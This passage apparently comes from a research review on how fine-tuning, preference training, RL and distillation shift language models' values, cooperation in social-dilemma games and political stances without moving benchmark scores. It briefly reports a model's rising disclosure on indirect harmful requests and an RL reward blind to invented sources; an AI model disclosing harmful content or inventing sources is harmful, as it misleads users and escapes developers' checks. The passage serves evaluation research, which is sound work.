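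SFT may have taught the models to take the payoffs into account, so this result doesn't prove that it makes them selfish. A model that chose at random would cooperate half the time whatever the payoffs. The base models came close to this in the donation game, where their cooperation rate stayed between 53% and 54% as cooperation became less rewarding. In the public goods and donation games, defection gives a higher payoff in any single round, whatever the others do. In the volunteering and joint project games, cooperating can give the higher payoff, depending on the other players' choices. The base models' high cooperation rates in those two games don't fit random choice well either, so this explanation can only be partial.

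Self-play also magnifies small differences. Every player is a copy of the same checkpoint, so a slightly less cooperative model also faces slightly less cooperative partners, and each round's defections enter the history that all of them read. Having different checkpoints play the same fixed partner would measure the change in the model itself. *CoopShift* partly does this by showing different checkpoints identical records of past play. Their choices depended on whether the instructions said the round was final or that another might follow, so a one-off decision is a poor guide to behaviour over many rounds.

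### What a gain in task performance can miss

A model's values can change while its benchmark scores stay the same. Bhatia and colleagues found no drop on four general benchmarks in the SFT runs that shifted stances by up to 0.38. Liu and colleagues found that scores on eight benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, common sense and instruction following, didn't change systematically with the mixture of opinions. Two models that gave opposite answers on most political questions could therefore look equally good to a developer who tested only their abilities. Three standard tests of social bias didn't consistently track the change either.

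Test scores can also rise while behaviour gets worse. Between SFT and DPO, the Apertus 8B model gained 7.5 points on its development tests, but its disclosure rate on indirect requests rose by 26 points. Training for helpfulness may have caused both changes. Tülu 3's final RL stage, which followed DPO, barely changed the model's habit of citing sources, and its verifiable rewards would not have penalised an invented source.

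Distillation can transfer a teacher model's values as well as its abilities. Liu and colleagues used their Llama models as teachers for three smaller models, with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. The students trained only on the teachers' answers to 5,000 questions about school mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, none of them opinion questions. Students of teachers that leaned towards one group still agreed with that group more often than students of teachers that leaned the other way. This difference appeared in the averages for every kind of task, student model and teacher training path. A team that distils a model to improve its mathematics would miss such a change in values if it tested only mathematics.

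Developers can catch some of these changes by running the same behavioural tests on the checkpoints before and after each stage. The tests should include harmless and harmful requests, direct and indirect requests, and conversations of realistic length. A KL penalty during SFT may also reduce unwanted drift. To anticipate a model's opinions, developers can also inspect the data before training. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, the stances in the SFT examples predicted the model's later stances well, and classifying a few thousand examples costs far less than training a model to find out.
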